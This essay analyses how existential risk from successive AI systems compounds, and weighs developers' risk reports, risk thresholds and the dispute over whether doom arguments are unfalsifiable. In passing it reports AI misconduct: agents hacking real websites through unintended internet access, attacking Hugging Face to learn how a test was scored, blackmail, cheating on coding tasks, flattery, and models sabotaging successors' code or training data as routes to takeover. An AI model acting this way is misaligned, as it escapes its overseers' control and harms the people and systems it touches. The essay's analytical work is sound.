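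A few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos had been an open model from the start. A wave of reports of critical software flaws in autumn 2026, called "Black October", then provided some evidence on the question. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. Lambert adds that finding a flaw is only one of several steps needed to do harm.

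This is moderately good evidence that wide access to hacking tools is survivable, but weak evidence about anything worse, because companies can repair their software after an attack and learn from it. If a weapon could kill almost everyone, having far more defenders than attackers helps only if the defenders stop every attempt to use it.

A compromise is to give defenders each new model first and accept that everyone else will have something similar within months. How much this helps depends on how quickly defences reach the people who need them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox security fixes to work out how to attack browsers that had not yet received them. It did so for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Software updates reach users within days or weeks, but equipping buildings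 with air filters or stockpiling vaccines would probably take much longer than the few months it takes open models to catch up.

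## Risk that builds up over successive AI systems

Even if one careful company built all the world's powerful AI, it would build many systems, and each might bring some risk of catastrophe. Modest risks from each system can compound into a large total risk, just as they can across many actors. This accumulation supports premise 1 for readers who have been thinking only about the next system, but it does not add another route to catastrophe.

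### From 5.25% to about 25%

The 2023 forum post that put the risk from the first AGI project at 5.25% multiplied the probabilities of four conditions, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold:

1. The system pursues goals in a way that would give it a reason to take over if it were misaligned (35%).
2. Its developers fail to align it (25%).
3. It gets access to real-world resources, because it escapes or because nobody confined it (75%).
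4. It is powerful enough to take over or otherwise cause doom, perhaps together with other AI systems (80%).

The product is 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.0525. The four conditions cover only misalignment, so this figure leaves out the risk that people misuse an AGI. The post also gives much gloomier figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%. Their product is about 45%, so even then people would probably survive the first project.

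The author estimated the total risk from all projects at about 25% by judgement, without calculating it. As developers gain practice and get help from aligned AI, the author expects them to become better at alignment and monitoring, which would make the second and third conditions much less likely. The first might become slightly more likely, and the fourth might become less likely because aligned systems could help fight misaligned ones. If the probabilities of the four conditions for some later project were 40%, 10%, 50% and 70%, its risk would be their product, 1.4%.

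The total risk depends on how quickly the hazard falls from one project to the next. Ten independent projects at a constant 5.25% give 1 − 0.9475¹⁰, or about 42%. If the hazard halves each time, the total is only about 10%, even over an endless series. An endless series gives 25% if the hazard falls by a little under a fifth each time. Five or six projects at the original 5.25% would also give roughly 25%, if people then stopped building AGI or made it completely safe.

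The calculation also depends on whether one trial is a project or a single model. If a project with a 5.25% risk produces five models, each model has a risk of about 1.1%. Mistakenly applying 5.25% to each of the 50 models from ten projects would give a total risk of 93% instead of 42%.

### When long-run survival is possible

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the hazards of successive systems. The chance of surviving the first n is

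(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

This is correct even if the systems are not independent, because each hazard is calculated given that people survived the earlier systems. If the series never ends and no single hazard is 100%, the chance of surviving every system is above zero if and only if the sum of the hazards is finite.

Since 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, the chance of survival is at most e raised to the power of minus the sum of the hazards. This bound shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some point add up to less than 1, so the chance of a catastrophe after that point is less than 100%. People also have some chance of reaching that point, so their overall chance of survival is above zero.

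| Hazard, starting at 5.25% | Total after 10 projects | After 1,000 | Endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 42% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 5.25% divided by the project's number | 14% | 33% | 100% |
| Falls by 18.5% each time | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| Halves each time | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The second row shows that catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the hazard falls towards zero, because it falls too slowly. But this can take a very long time. In that row, the total passes 50% only after almost 300,000 projects. The argument that a constant risk makes doom inevitable is mathematically correct, but it also needs an estimate of how many systems people will build in the period that matters.

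### What survival teaches

People don't know the hazard, and each system they survive is evidence that it is low. Suppose every system has the same hazard, which is equally likely to be 10% or 0.5%. The average is again 5.25%. If people survive ten systems, the probability that the hazard is 10% falls from 50% to 27%, and their estimate for the eleventh system falls to about 3%.

In this example, people have learned more about the danger they were already in, but the systems have not become safer. People's estimate of the danger cannot fall below 0.5%, however long their good luck lasts. The hazards would add up to a finite sum only if they made the systems safer or stopped building them.

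Surviving the early systems is much weaker evidence that later, more powerful ones are safe if the early ones were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each of the first ten had only a 1% chance of being powerful enough, which would make the two possible hazards 0.1% and 0.005% per system. Surviving all ten would then lower the probability of the more dangerous case only from 50% to 49.8%.

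Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on this kind of learning. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread misalignment unlikely in these two, since Anthropic trained them in similar ways and had not seen such misalignment in the earlier ones. Anthropic also notes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, a limitation that weakens the claim.

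Learning from a clean record also requires people to notice when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret, so its monitoring would probably have revealed serious misalignment. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not reassured. In one set of Anthropic's tests, AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI. An outside assessment could help, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight.

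### Systems that share faults

Systems built by the same methods tend to have the same faults, so ten of them are not ten independent trials. This is a good objection to the 42% total. In the example with two possible hazards, the average chance that the first system causes a catastrophe is still 5.25%, but the chance of a catastrophe among the first ten is 35% rather than 42%. In the most extreme case, the systems share a single fault, so either the first one causes a catastrophe or none of them does, and the total is 5.25%. The source of the four-condition estimate accepts that outcomes will be highly correlated, but still expects many chances to fail.

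The extreme case assumes that a shared fault would be apparent at once. But a fault might have no effect until systems become capable enough. The earlier systems would then all look safe, and their successors could all become dangerous at about the same time.

A misaligned system can also make the next one more likely to be misaligned. Anthropic's August report considers eight ways in which misalignment could contribute to catastrophe, and in two of them a model helps future misaligned models, either by leaving hidden weaknesses in code or by tampering with their training data. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of being badly misaligned if its predecessor was sound, but a 60% chance if its predecessor was misaligned. If the first system's chance is 2%, the second's is about 3.2%, and the chance for later systems rises towards 4.8%. The risk more than doubles even though the developers' methods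 haven't changed.

### One decisive attempt or a long series

Yudkowsky thinks people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. On this view, the first system able to take over either does so or, if it is aligned, helps prevent anyone from building a dangerous one later. Nearly all the risk comes from that system, so developers should do most of their safety work before it exists, and having survived weaker systems is little reassurance.

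The 2023 post's author used to hold a similar view, but came to expect a long series of increasingly powerful AGIs, partly because of evidence that progress would be slower and smoother. On the post's figures, the first project accounts for 5.25 of the 25 percentage points, so almost 80% of the danger comes later. The author concludes that alignment methods must keep working as systems become more capable, since a method that works on one system may fail on a stronger successor. The author also concludes that people should limit the spread of the technology needed to build AGI, because later developers may be less careful than the first and have less experience of success.

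The two views are less opposed than they look, because each system that exceeds all earlier ones in capability is a first attempt at its own level. If the increases in capability are small, developers can discover a problem in a system only slightly more dangerous than the last. If the increases are large, developers may face a new decisive attempt each time, and practice will lower the hazard much less than the post's author hopes.

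The difference also affects the case for slowing down. If people build the same number of systems with the same hazards over 40 years instead of 20, the total risk is the same but is spread over a longer period. A slower pace reduces the total risk only if developers use the extra time to make the next system safer, or if it leads people to build fewer dangerous systems.

### How a developer judges a new system

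Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models during 2026. In February, its *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that errors in its training and monitoring showed a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". By August the rating was "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept that rating for Claude Fable 5.1 and attributed it to greater uncertainty after those incidents.

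So the stated risk rose over six months, when long-run safety requires it to fall. That is a short period, and the last change came from new doubts about the evidence, not a measured increase in danger. But readers can't tell how much risk is building up from a word like "low". Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Suppose it publishes three a year for 20 years, and each covers the danger until the next. The total risk over those 20 years is 26% if "low" means 0.5% per report, and 3% if it means 0.05%.

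A developer can also compare a new model with existing ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier beyond our most capable model". If people could already get the same help elsewhere, this is a fair reason to expect little extra misuse. It is weaker evidence against extra misalignment, since a model that is no more capable than its predecessor can still have new faults.

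Judging a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline is dangerous when the baseline itself becomes riskier. If a company lets each model be 10% riskier than the last, the twentieth successor will be 6.7 times as risky as the original, although no single increase looked large. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Two companies that use each other's latest model as the baseline could both become steadily more dangerous while each reports that it adds little risk.

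A company's marginal risk is the risk its models add to what other companies' models already create. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and the risk of catastrophic misuse is 10% if at least one of those models is available. Each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero, because the risk would stay at 10% if it withdrew only its own model, but together the ten companies expose everyone to that risk.

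The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July deals with this problem partly through disclosure. For each type of threat, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own marginal contribution is small. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish its comparison with competitors. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

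Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment because, if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace of AI development. That is a serious argument about competition, but without the commitment, the policy doesn't guarantee a limit on absolute risk.

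### Does anyone set a limit on the total?

When Anthropic introduced its current risk reports in February 2026, it said they "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Each report adds up the risks from every model the public can use on a given date, as well as some used only inside the company. As thezvi notes, the August report covers misalignment risk only from present models, although that includes the ways they might corrupt future ones.

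The policy comes closest to a cumulative standard in a recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely in the future. This covers a system's effect on later risks, which an assessment of immediate harm would miss. But the policy gives no figure for "substantially", and it sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, either for a single model or for all the models Anthropic will ever build combined.

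Assessments that cover several companies are also beginning to appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered one month, so it shows how outsiders could assess several developers together but not how much risk those developers will accumulate over many years.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds, which limit risk itself. They used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for particular safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, capability thresholds were still the most common approach in 2026. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to improve its security, but the threshold doesn't limit how much risk remains or how many times the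 company can take that risk.

Other industries do set numerical limits. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Because this limit is a rate, anyone can calculate the risk over many flights. At exactly that limit, ten million flight-hours would carry about a 1% chance of such a failure. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

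A limit on AI risk would have to cover all developers' systems together, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once and would affect everybody. If people were willing to accept a 1% total risk over a century, that would allow about 0.01% a year. If developers around the world produced 20 dangerous new systems a year, each system could add only 0.0005%, or five in a million. If they produced 40, each could add only half as much.

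One objection is that nobody can measure a probability that small. People would need to survive about 600,000 comparable systems to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the hazard is below five in a million. A developer would instead have to show that the system lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, or that its safeguards would hold even if it tried to cause one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes between using a risk limit directly in decisions and using it indirectly. A company could use a risk budget indirectly by requiring stronger safeguards as the number of systems grows, without claiming to know the exact risk from each one.

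## The objection that the argument changes when challenged

Some critics believe that no evidence could count against the argument from many routes. They say that when they show one route is implausible, the argument's defenders turn to another, concede nothing and stay as worried as before. In *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, Hickey made this complaint about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reading it as a list of possibilities that all end in extinction, where disproving one only makes another appear. In *Against doom and pause AI*, SE Gyges says that pessimists kept their opinions after several developments that should have changed them, and concludes that the opinions don't rest on evidence and that "the goalposts will always move".

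The objection is strongest against someone who gives a number. Suppose a defender cites four routes and puts the total risk at 34%. A critic shows that misalignment is very unlikely, and the defender starts talking about misuse. The critic answers that too, so the defender brings up war, and later goes back to misalignment. If the defender still puts the risk at 34% at the end, that figure was never based on the routes.

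### Switching grounds in mid-argument

The philosopher Peter Suber used the term "logical rudeness" for ways of escaping criticism that violate the norms of debate without necessarily breaking any rule of logic. Yudkowsky took up the idea in *Logical Rudeness*, where he describes an optimist about AI who kept switching arguments. The optimist claimed to be on course to build AGI within five years and saw no need to work on its safety, saying that all AIs are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky made headway against that argument, the optimist said that safe AI was clearly too hard, because Yudkowsky's own institute hadn't managed it. When Yudkowsky made headway against that too, the optimist returned to the first argument.

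Yudkowsky objects to people switching reasons without admitting that the first one is in doubt. He thinks people who lose a point should openly withdraw it. He also thinks they should begin with their most important reason, since otherwise the other side may spend an hour refuting one that never mattered.

He also objects to people who quietly weaken their claims. Some critics told him that his institute's work was unnecessary or impossible, then said it had a 10% chance of being necessary, which was enough to justify funding it. Pessimists can do the same. A defender who first claims that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and later says that even a 5% risk is unacceptable, may be right about the 5% but has abandoned the original claim.

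People can change which outcome they mean by "doom", as well as how probable they say it is. *Varieties of Doom* divides "doom" into seven layers, including people's despair at being inferior to machines and humanity's destruction by a successor species. It calls the usual talk of doom a "seven way motte-and-bailey", meaning that people assert a bold claim and retreat to a safer one when challenged. Those who stop believing in one layer transfer their anxiety to another, so discussion rarely changes anybody's mind. A fixed definition prevents people from switching outcomes. Under the definition of existential catastrophe used here, for example, widespread despair would count only if humanity also permanently lost most of its potential.

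### How the arguments have changed

The history of the argument gives this charge some support. *Superintelligence* relied on two ideas, that AI might have the wrong goals and that its abilities would probably jump suddenly. The jump explained how one system could get far ahead of all the others, why people couldn't fix alignment by trial and error, and how a system could hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

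By 2019 Paul Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts were defending versions without the jump, in which misaligned systems spread through the economy and human values slowly lose influence. Others had dropped misalignment too, and warned instead of misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one. It was often unclear whether the harm would be existential, or why AI was more dangerous in these ways than any other important technology.

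Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, noticed at a conference in January 2019 how much people's reasons for concern varied. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six serious arguments. A person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest, though Ngo admits that they overlap. Ngo sees it as a warning sign of motivated reasoning when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons.

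The change may have a more innocent explanation. Newcomers may have joined because of the original arguments, found fault with them and developed their own. Readers may also have mistaken what the founders emphasized for everything they believed. Every young field revises its arguments, so the change counts against this field only if it is greater than one would expect from a field studying a real danger.

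Suppose, as a guess, that a field studying a real danger has a 60% chance of replacing its main argument within a decade, and a field studying an imaginary one has an 80% chance. Someone who thought the danger equally likely to be real or imaginary, and then saw the field replace its main argument within a decade, should lower the probability that the danger is real only slightly, from 50% to 43%.

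Losing a particular premise can matter more. Gyges points out that people once feared an AI that would rapidly improve itself in somebody's basement, but today's models need far more computing power and electricity than a basement could supply. That leaves perhaps five companies to watch, instead of thousands of places where something could go badly wrong. Anyone who relied on the basement scenario should now be less worried, unless they can name something else they have learned that offsets the change.

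### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, say they want to answer critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. But they complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to" (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, as the closest thing to a standard case. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett of MIRI who rated strategies with Scher.)

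Barnett and colleagues' main objection is that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book can fit any observation. The theory is that training gives AI strange goals nobody intended, and that a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone while pursuing them. When a model behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence, because training rewarded it for seeming friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could just as easily suspect a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office of poisoning them. When models behave badly, Yudkowsky and Soares count this as evidence for the theory. They list six examples, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, all of which Barnett and colleagues consider rare and distinctly human.

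This is a different fault from switching routes, because someone who switches among four theories can still have each one refuted, while a single theory that fits every observation can't be refuted at all. But the essay makes this charge only against the misalignment route, so even if Barnett and colleagues are right on every point, the cases for misuse, competition and gradual erosion are no weaker.

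Events since then partly support both sides. Barnett and colleagues wrote that language models had become dramatically more controllable as developers found and patched problems. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But those agents were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored, and Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its grading, among the most plausible future risks.

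S.K.'s line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, begins by condensing the book's argument into a few sentences per chapter, which suggests that the argument is clear enough to dispute. S.K. also argues that nobody has caught a model plotting to kill everyone because no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. This is reasonable, but it means that good behaviour today is little evidence of how later systems will behave, which was Barnett and colleagues' complaint. Towards the end, S.K. argues that building superintelligence would be a bad idea even if the chance of genocide were only 20%. That may well be true, but it doesn't support the claim in the book's title.

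On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Barnett and colleagues objected that critics should draw on several texts and answer the best version of an argument, as academics do. Another replied that a critic who improves an argument may refute something its authors never believed. The second reader thought it was fair to judge Yudkowsky and Soares by their book because they had taken great care over it, but agreed that refuting them doesn't refute everyone else who worries about AI.

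The complaint that there is no standard argument is only partly fair. Daniel Kokotajlo, answering Hickey, recommended Carlsmith's report, which sets out its premises one by one. Grace's essay for AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, states a basic case and then lists its gaps. But much of the field's thinking has never been published. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts because many of their opinions existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher, supports the growth of the field but wants much closer analysis of its arguments before urging people to leave other good work for it.

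### Several arguments for one conclusion

According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, Barnett and Erdil also find it suspicious that people reach the same conclusion by so many different arguments. Erdil contrasts them with economists, who mostly give the same few reasons why tariffs are harmful. The post replies that economists have a vast amount of data on tariffs, and that a better comparison might be the AI researchers who expected human-level AI soon but disagreed about whether it would come from learning to play games or from larger language models. These researchers agreed that more computing power would lead to more intelligence, and events have largely supported that idea. The author therefore doesn't treat the variety of arguments as strong evidence against the danger, but is wary of anyone who assigns it a high probability.

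Richard Kennaway's shorter answer to Hickey was that nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable, even though an aeroplane can fail in many ways and an engineer who fixes one fatal defect may find another. The comparison justifies listing possible failures, but engineers have wreckage and test results to learn from, so it doesn't show that the failures on this particular list are likely. Another reader pointed out that a patient critic can work through the whole list unless it is infinite.

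The objection also depends on the same person making both arguments. If a critic answers Yudkowsky on misalignment and somebody else then raises misuse, neither speaker has changed their argument. Soares, for instance, is fairly optimistic about misuse if people solve the other problems, while one forum writer thinks malicious people are a much greater threat than rogue AI.

The same writer argued that flawed rogue systems would attack too early and lose. A commenter replied that if one AI fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. The commenter complained that critics stop after describing an AI that doesn't end the world, believing they have refuted the whole story. The writer answered that early failures change what happens later, since people would respond by making takeover harder.

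This is a much better answer than refuting a single scenario, because it also covers the later systems. The writer also described two ways things could go well. In one, specialised AIs outperform general ones at every task, and the first "AGI" is only a manager that assigns work to the specialised AIs. In the other, early AIs rebel so often that governments ban the designs responsible. Both stories are specific enough for defenders to dispute.

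A critic can reject a particular argument without having to describe a good future. But a critic who says that the total risk is low has to explain why the other routes, and the systems that come later, are unlikely to end in catastrophe.

### What a fair arguer owes

A defender can answer the objection by writing down a probability for each route before the debate starts. Suppose these are 20% for misalignment, 10% for misuse, and 5% each for competition and gradual erosion. If the routes are independent, the chance of catastrophe by at least one of them is about 35%. If a critic then refutes misalignment, the defender must lower that figure to about 19%, but can go on to discuss misuse without changing the subject, because the defender assigned it 10% at the start.

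A route that nobody mentioned until objections had weakened the others deserves more suspicion, because the defender went looking for it with the conclusion already in mind. It may still be real, but if the original estimate included an allowance for unknown routes, the new route's probability should normally come out of that allowance instead of adding to the total.

Refuting one route may also make the others less credible. Suppose all four estimates depend on the same style of reasoning, such as speculation about systems far more capable than any that exist, and there is an even chance that this reasoning is reliable. Each route has an 18% chance of leading to catastrophe if the reasoning is reliable and a 2% chance if it isn't. The average is 10% per route, and the total chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 31%. Suppose also that critics would refute a given route 20% of the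 time if the reasoning were reliable and 80% of the time if it weren't. After one refutation, the chance that the reasoning is reliable falls from 50% to 20%, and the total for the remaining three routes is about 14%. A defender who removed the refuted route but trusted the reasoning as much as before would estimate 25%.

How much trust is lost should depend on what went wrong. Showing that a certain virus is harder to make than people thought gives no reason to doubt an argument about war. But if a critic shows that the defender treated every possible danger as a probable one, all four estimates are in doubt.

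Defenders should also say what evidence would lower each figure. One reply to Hickey suggests that experts on both sides should agree beforehand on observations that would be more or less likely if Bostrom were right. The two sides must make different predictions about these observations. For example, pessimists correctly predicted that AI would become much more capable, but so did many optimists, so that success doesn't help decide between them. Gyges, who demands such tests from pessimists, also offers one, and would worry more if new computers or algorithms needed much less energy.

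### Optimists who change their reasons

Sceptics disagree with one another as well, and a list of their reasons for doubt can grow as easily as a list of dangers. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* notes that some sceptics expect alignment to be easy, while others expect it to be hard but think people can control AI anyway. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists many more reasons for doubt, including that predictions of enormous change are usually wrong, that financial markets show no sign that investors expect superintelligence soon, and that people invent AI doom to satisfy a psychological need.

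An optimist may hold several of these views at once and move between them, provided each has its own probability. Cappelen and colleagues' four safeguards work this way. But some reasons for optimism exclude each other. An optimist might be 60% confident that AI will never be very powerful, and also 60% confident that very powerful AI will protect people from rogue systems. These outcomes can't both happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If the second figure is instead conditional on AI becoming very powerful, it adds only 24 percentage points to the first (0.4 × 0.6).

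Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe by finding problems and fixing them, as happened with cars and planes. This view can also fit almost any evidence. If a model behaves well, that counts as evidence that the method works, and if it behaves badly, developers have found another problem to fix. To avoid their own objection, Barnett and colleagues would have to say in advance what would show that the method was failing, such as a serious fault returning in several successive models after developers said they had fixed it.

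## What is gained by blocking one route

Closing a route lowers the total risk only by the probability that this route alone would have led to catastrophe. In a future where misalignment and misuse would each be enough, solving alignment still leaves a catastrophe from misuse. If the routes are independent, the saving from closing route i is

pᵢ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) for every other route j.

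In the running example, blocking one route lowers the total risk by 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7.3 percentage points. If each route has a 60% chance instead, blocking one lowers the total risk by 0.6 × 0.4³, or only 3.8 points, although the route is six times as dangerous.

| Routes closed | Total risk, four at 10% | Saved by the latest closure | Total risk, four at 60% | Saved by the latest closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
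| None | 34.4% | | 97.4% | |
| One | 27.1% | 7.3 points | 93.6% | 3.8 points |
| Two | 19.0% | 8.1 points | 84.0% | 9.6 points |
| Three | 10.0% | 9.0 points | 60.0% | 24.0 points |
| Four | 0% | 10.0 points | 0% | 60.0 points |

Closing a route that has a 60% chance of causing catastrophe multiplies the chance of survival by 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). With four such routes, the first closure adds only 3.8 percentage points because the chance of survival starts at 2.6%, while the last raises it from 40% to 100%. The more overdetermined the catastrophe, the less a single fix achieves, and the more the gain from all the fixes together exceeds the sum of their separate gains. Here the separate gains add up to about 15 points, but closing all four routes adds 97. If four funders could each close one route, and each assumed the others would do nothing, all four might decide it wasn't worth the money.

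Closing one route can lower the risk by less when the routes are dependent. In the earlier model where good or bad government affects every route, exactly one route is open in 10.4% of futures, so closing one of the four lowers the risk by an average of 2.6 percentage points instead of 7.3. Hybrids increase the benefit of closing a route, because doing so also prevents every hybrid that needs it. In the example of a misaligned system that exploits a coup, preventing either part removes the full 3 points of risk.

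### Sharing the credit

How much each closure appears to achieve depends on the order in which people close the routes. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, deals with this by averaging each route's saving over every possible order. For the earlier example of four large independent risks, the results are:

| Route | Saved if closed first | Saved if closed last | Shapley value |
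|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 12.6 points | 60 points | 32.5 points |
| Misuse | 8.4 points | 50 points | 25.6 points |
| Competition | 5.6 points | 40 points | 19.5 points |
| Gradual erosion | 3.6 points | 30 points | 14.0 points |

The Shapley values add up to 91.6 points, the total risk, so they are a reasonable way to divide credit among people who have closed all four routes. But they are a poor guide to what to do next. Closing only the gradual erosion route would reduce the risk by 3.6 points, not by its Shapley value of 14, so a project that reduced the risk by 5 points for the same money would be better.

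### Large risks and small ones

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to all existential risks. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he puts the risk from AI over the next 100 years at one in ten and the total risk from all causes at one in six. If the risk from AI is independent of the others, the others together total about 7.4%. Eliminating the risk from AI would then lower the total risk by 9.3 percentage points rather than ten.

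Ord also points out that eliminating a larger risk has a disproportionate effect on the total. Independent risks of 90% and 10% give a total of 91%. Eliminating the larger lowers the total by 81 percentage points and eliminating the smaller lowers it by one, although the larger is only nine times the size. Positive correlation between the risks widens the difference. If the smaller risk arises only in futures where the larger one does too, eliminating the smaller one alone doesn't lower the total.

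When risks are equally easy to reduce, or nobody knows which is easier, Ord recommends that the world divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total risk. A single funder should then give to whichever risks the world underfunds by that standard.

Often some risks are easier to reduce than others. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best way to divide a budget among independent risks when this is so. If s is the chance of surviving a risk and each dollar raises that chance by a, then a dollar multiplies humanity's overall chance of survival by 1 + a/s, so it should go to the risk with the lowest s/a. For example, if the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because the overall chance of survival becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%)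 rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

The researchers also asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. The 2,072 participants who passed an attention check tended to spread the money too evenly and to give too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. Showing some participants how many times full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each disaster didn't improve their choices. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one by one. They didn't test policymakers, and they assumed that every dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the last, which they admit is usually unrealistic.

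The effect is modest when every risk is small. In a forum discussion of the study, Elga calculated that a slight improvement in a 90% chance of survival is worth only 10% more than the same improvement in a 99% chance. Someone who thinks each route has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe can focus on whichever risk is easiest to reduce. But if one route has a 60% chance and another 10%, a one-point reduction in the larger risk is worth 2.25 times as much as the same reduction in the smaller one.

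### Thorstad on background risk

Even if people blocked every route to AI catastrophe, something else could destroy humanity later. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of the value of preventing existential catastrophe often ignore this background risk, and that correcting this and two other mistakes substantially lowers them.

A simple model that Thorstad has used shows why. Suppose every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. If people survive this century, they can expect 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the expected gain is

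f × r × 1/r = f centuries.

Halving the risk for this century gains half a century, whatever r is. If r is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. If r is 1%, halving it adds half a point, and survival is worth a hundred centuries. In this model, a pessimist therefore can't argue that prevention is more valuable because the danger is greater. A project that lowers the risk by a fixed one point is less valuable if the risk is high, since it gains a full century when r is 1% but only a twentieth of a century when r is 20%.

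The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", and that the risk will be very low afterwards. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving this century's risk adds about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, prevention is overwhelmingly valuable only if the dangerous period lasts less than 50 centuries, the risk then falls below 1% per century, and each century is more valuable than the one before. Thorstad considered three arguments for expecting such a period to end and found them unconvincing.

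*Existential Risk and Growth* suggests that people may already be advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In its economic model, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival. In some cases, though, returns to research diminish so quickly that people can't avoid an eventual catastrophe. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thinks the hopeful result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough.

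The calculation above assumes that action taken now affects only this century, but a reliable method of alignment might protect later ones too. If it permanently reduced the risk from 20% to 10% per century, the expected number of centuries survived would rise from four to nine, a gain of five centuries instead of half a century. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to cover different degrees of persistence.

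Thorstad's argument is strongest against the claim that preventing extinction matters vastly more than anything else. Half a century of life for everyone on Earth is still worth a great deal. But *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model to argue that people who come to think extinction is more likely will probably become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

### Does alignment work speed up other dangers?

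Alignment work that closes one route may speed up other dangers. Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly learned racial slurs from its users. RLHF later made ChatGPT polite enough for customers, governments and the media, and Nielsen thinks its success helped start the race to build superintelligence.

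In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) was torn about working on real systems, which might be the only way to learn how to make them safe but also speeds up their development. By 2025, Nielsen believed that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely.

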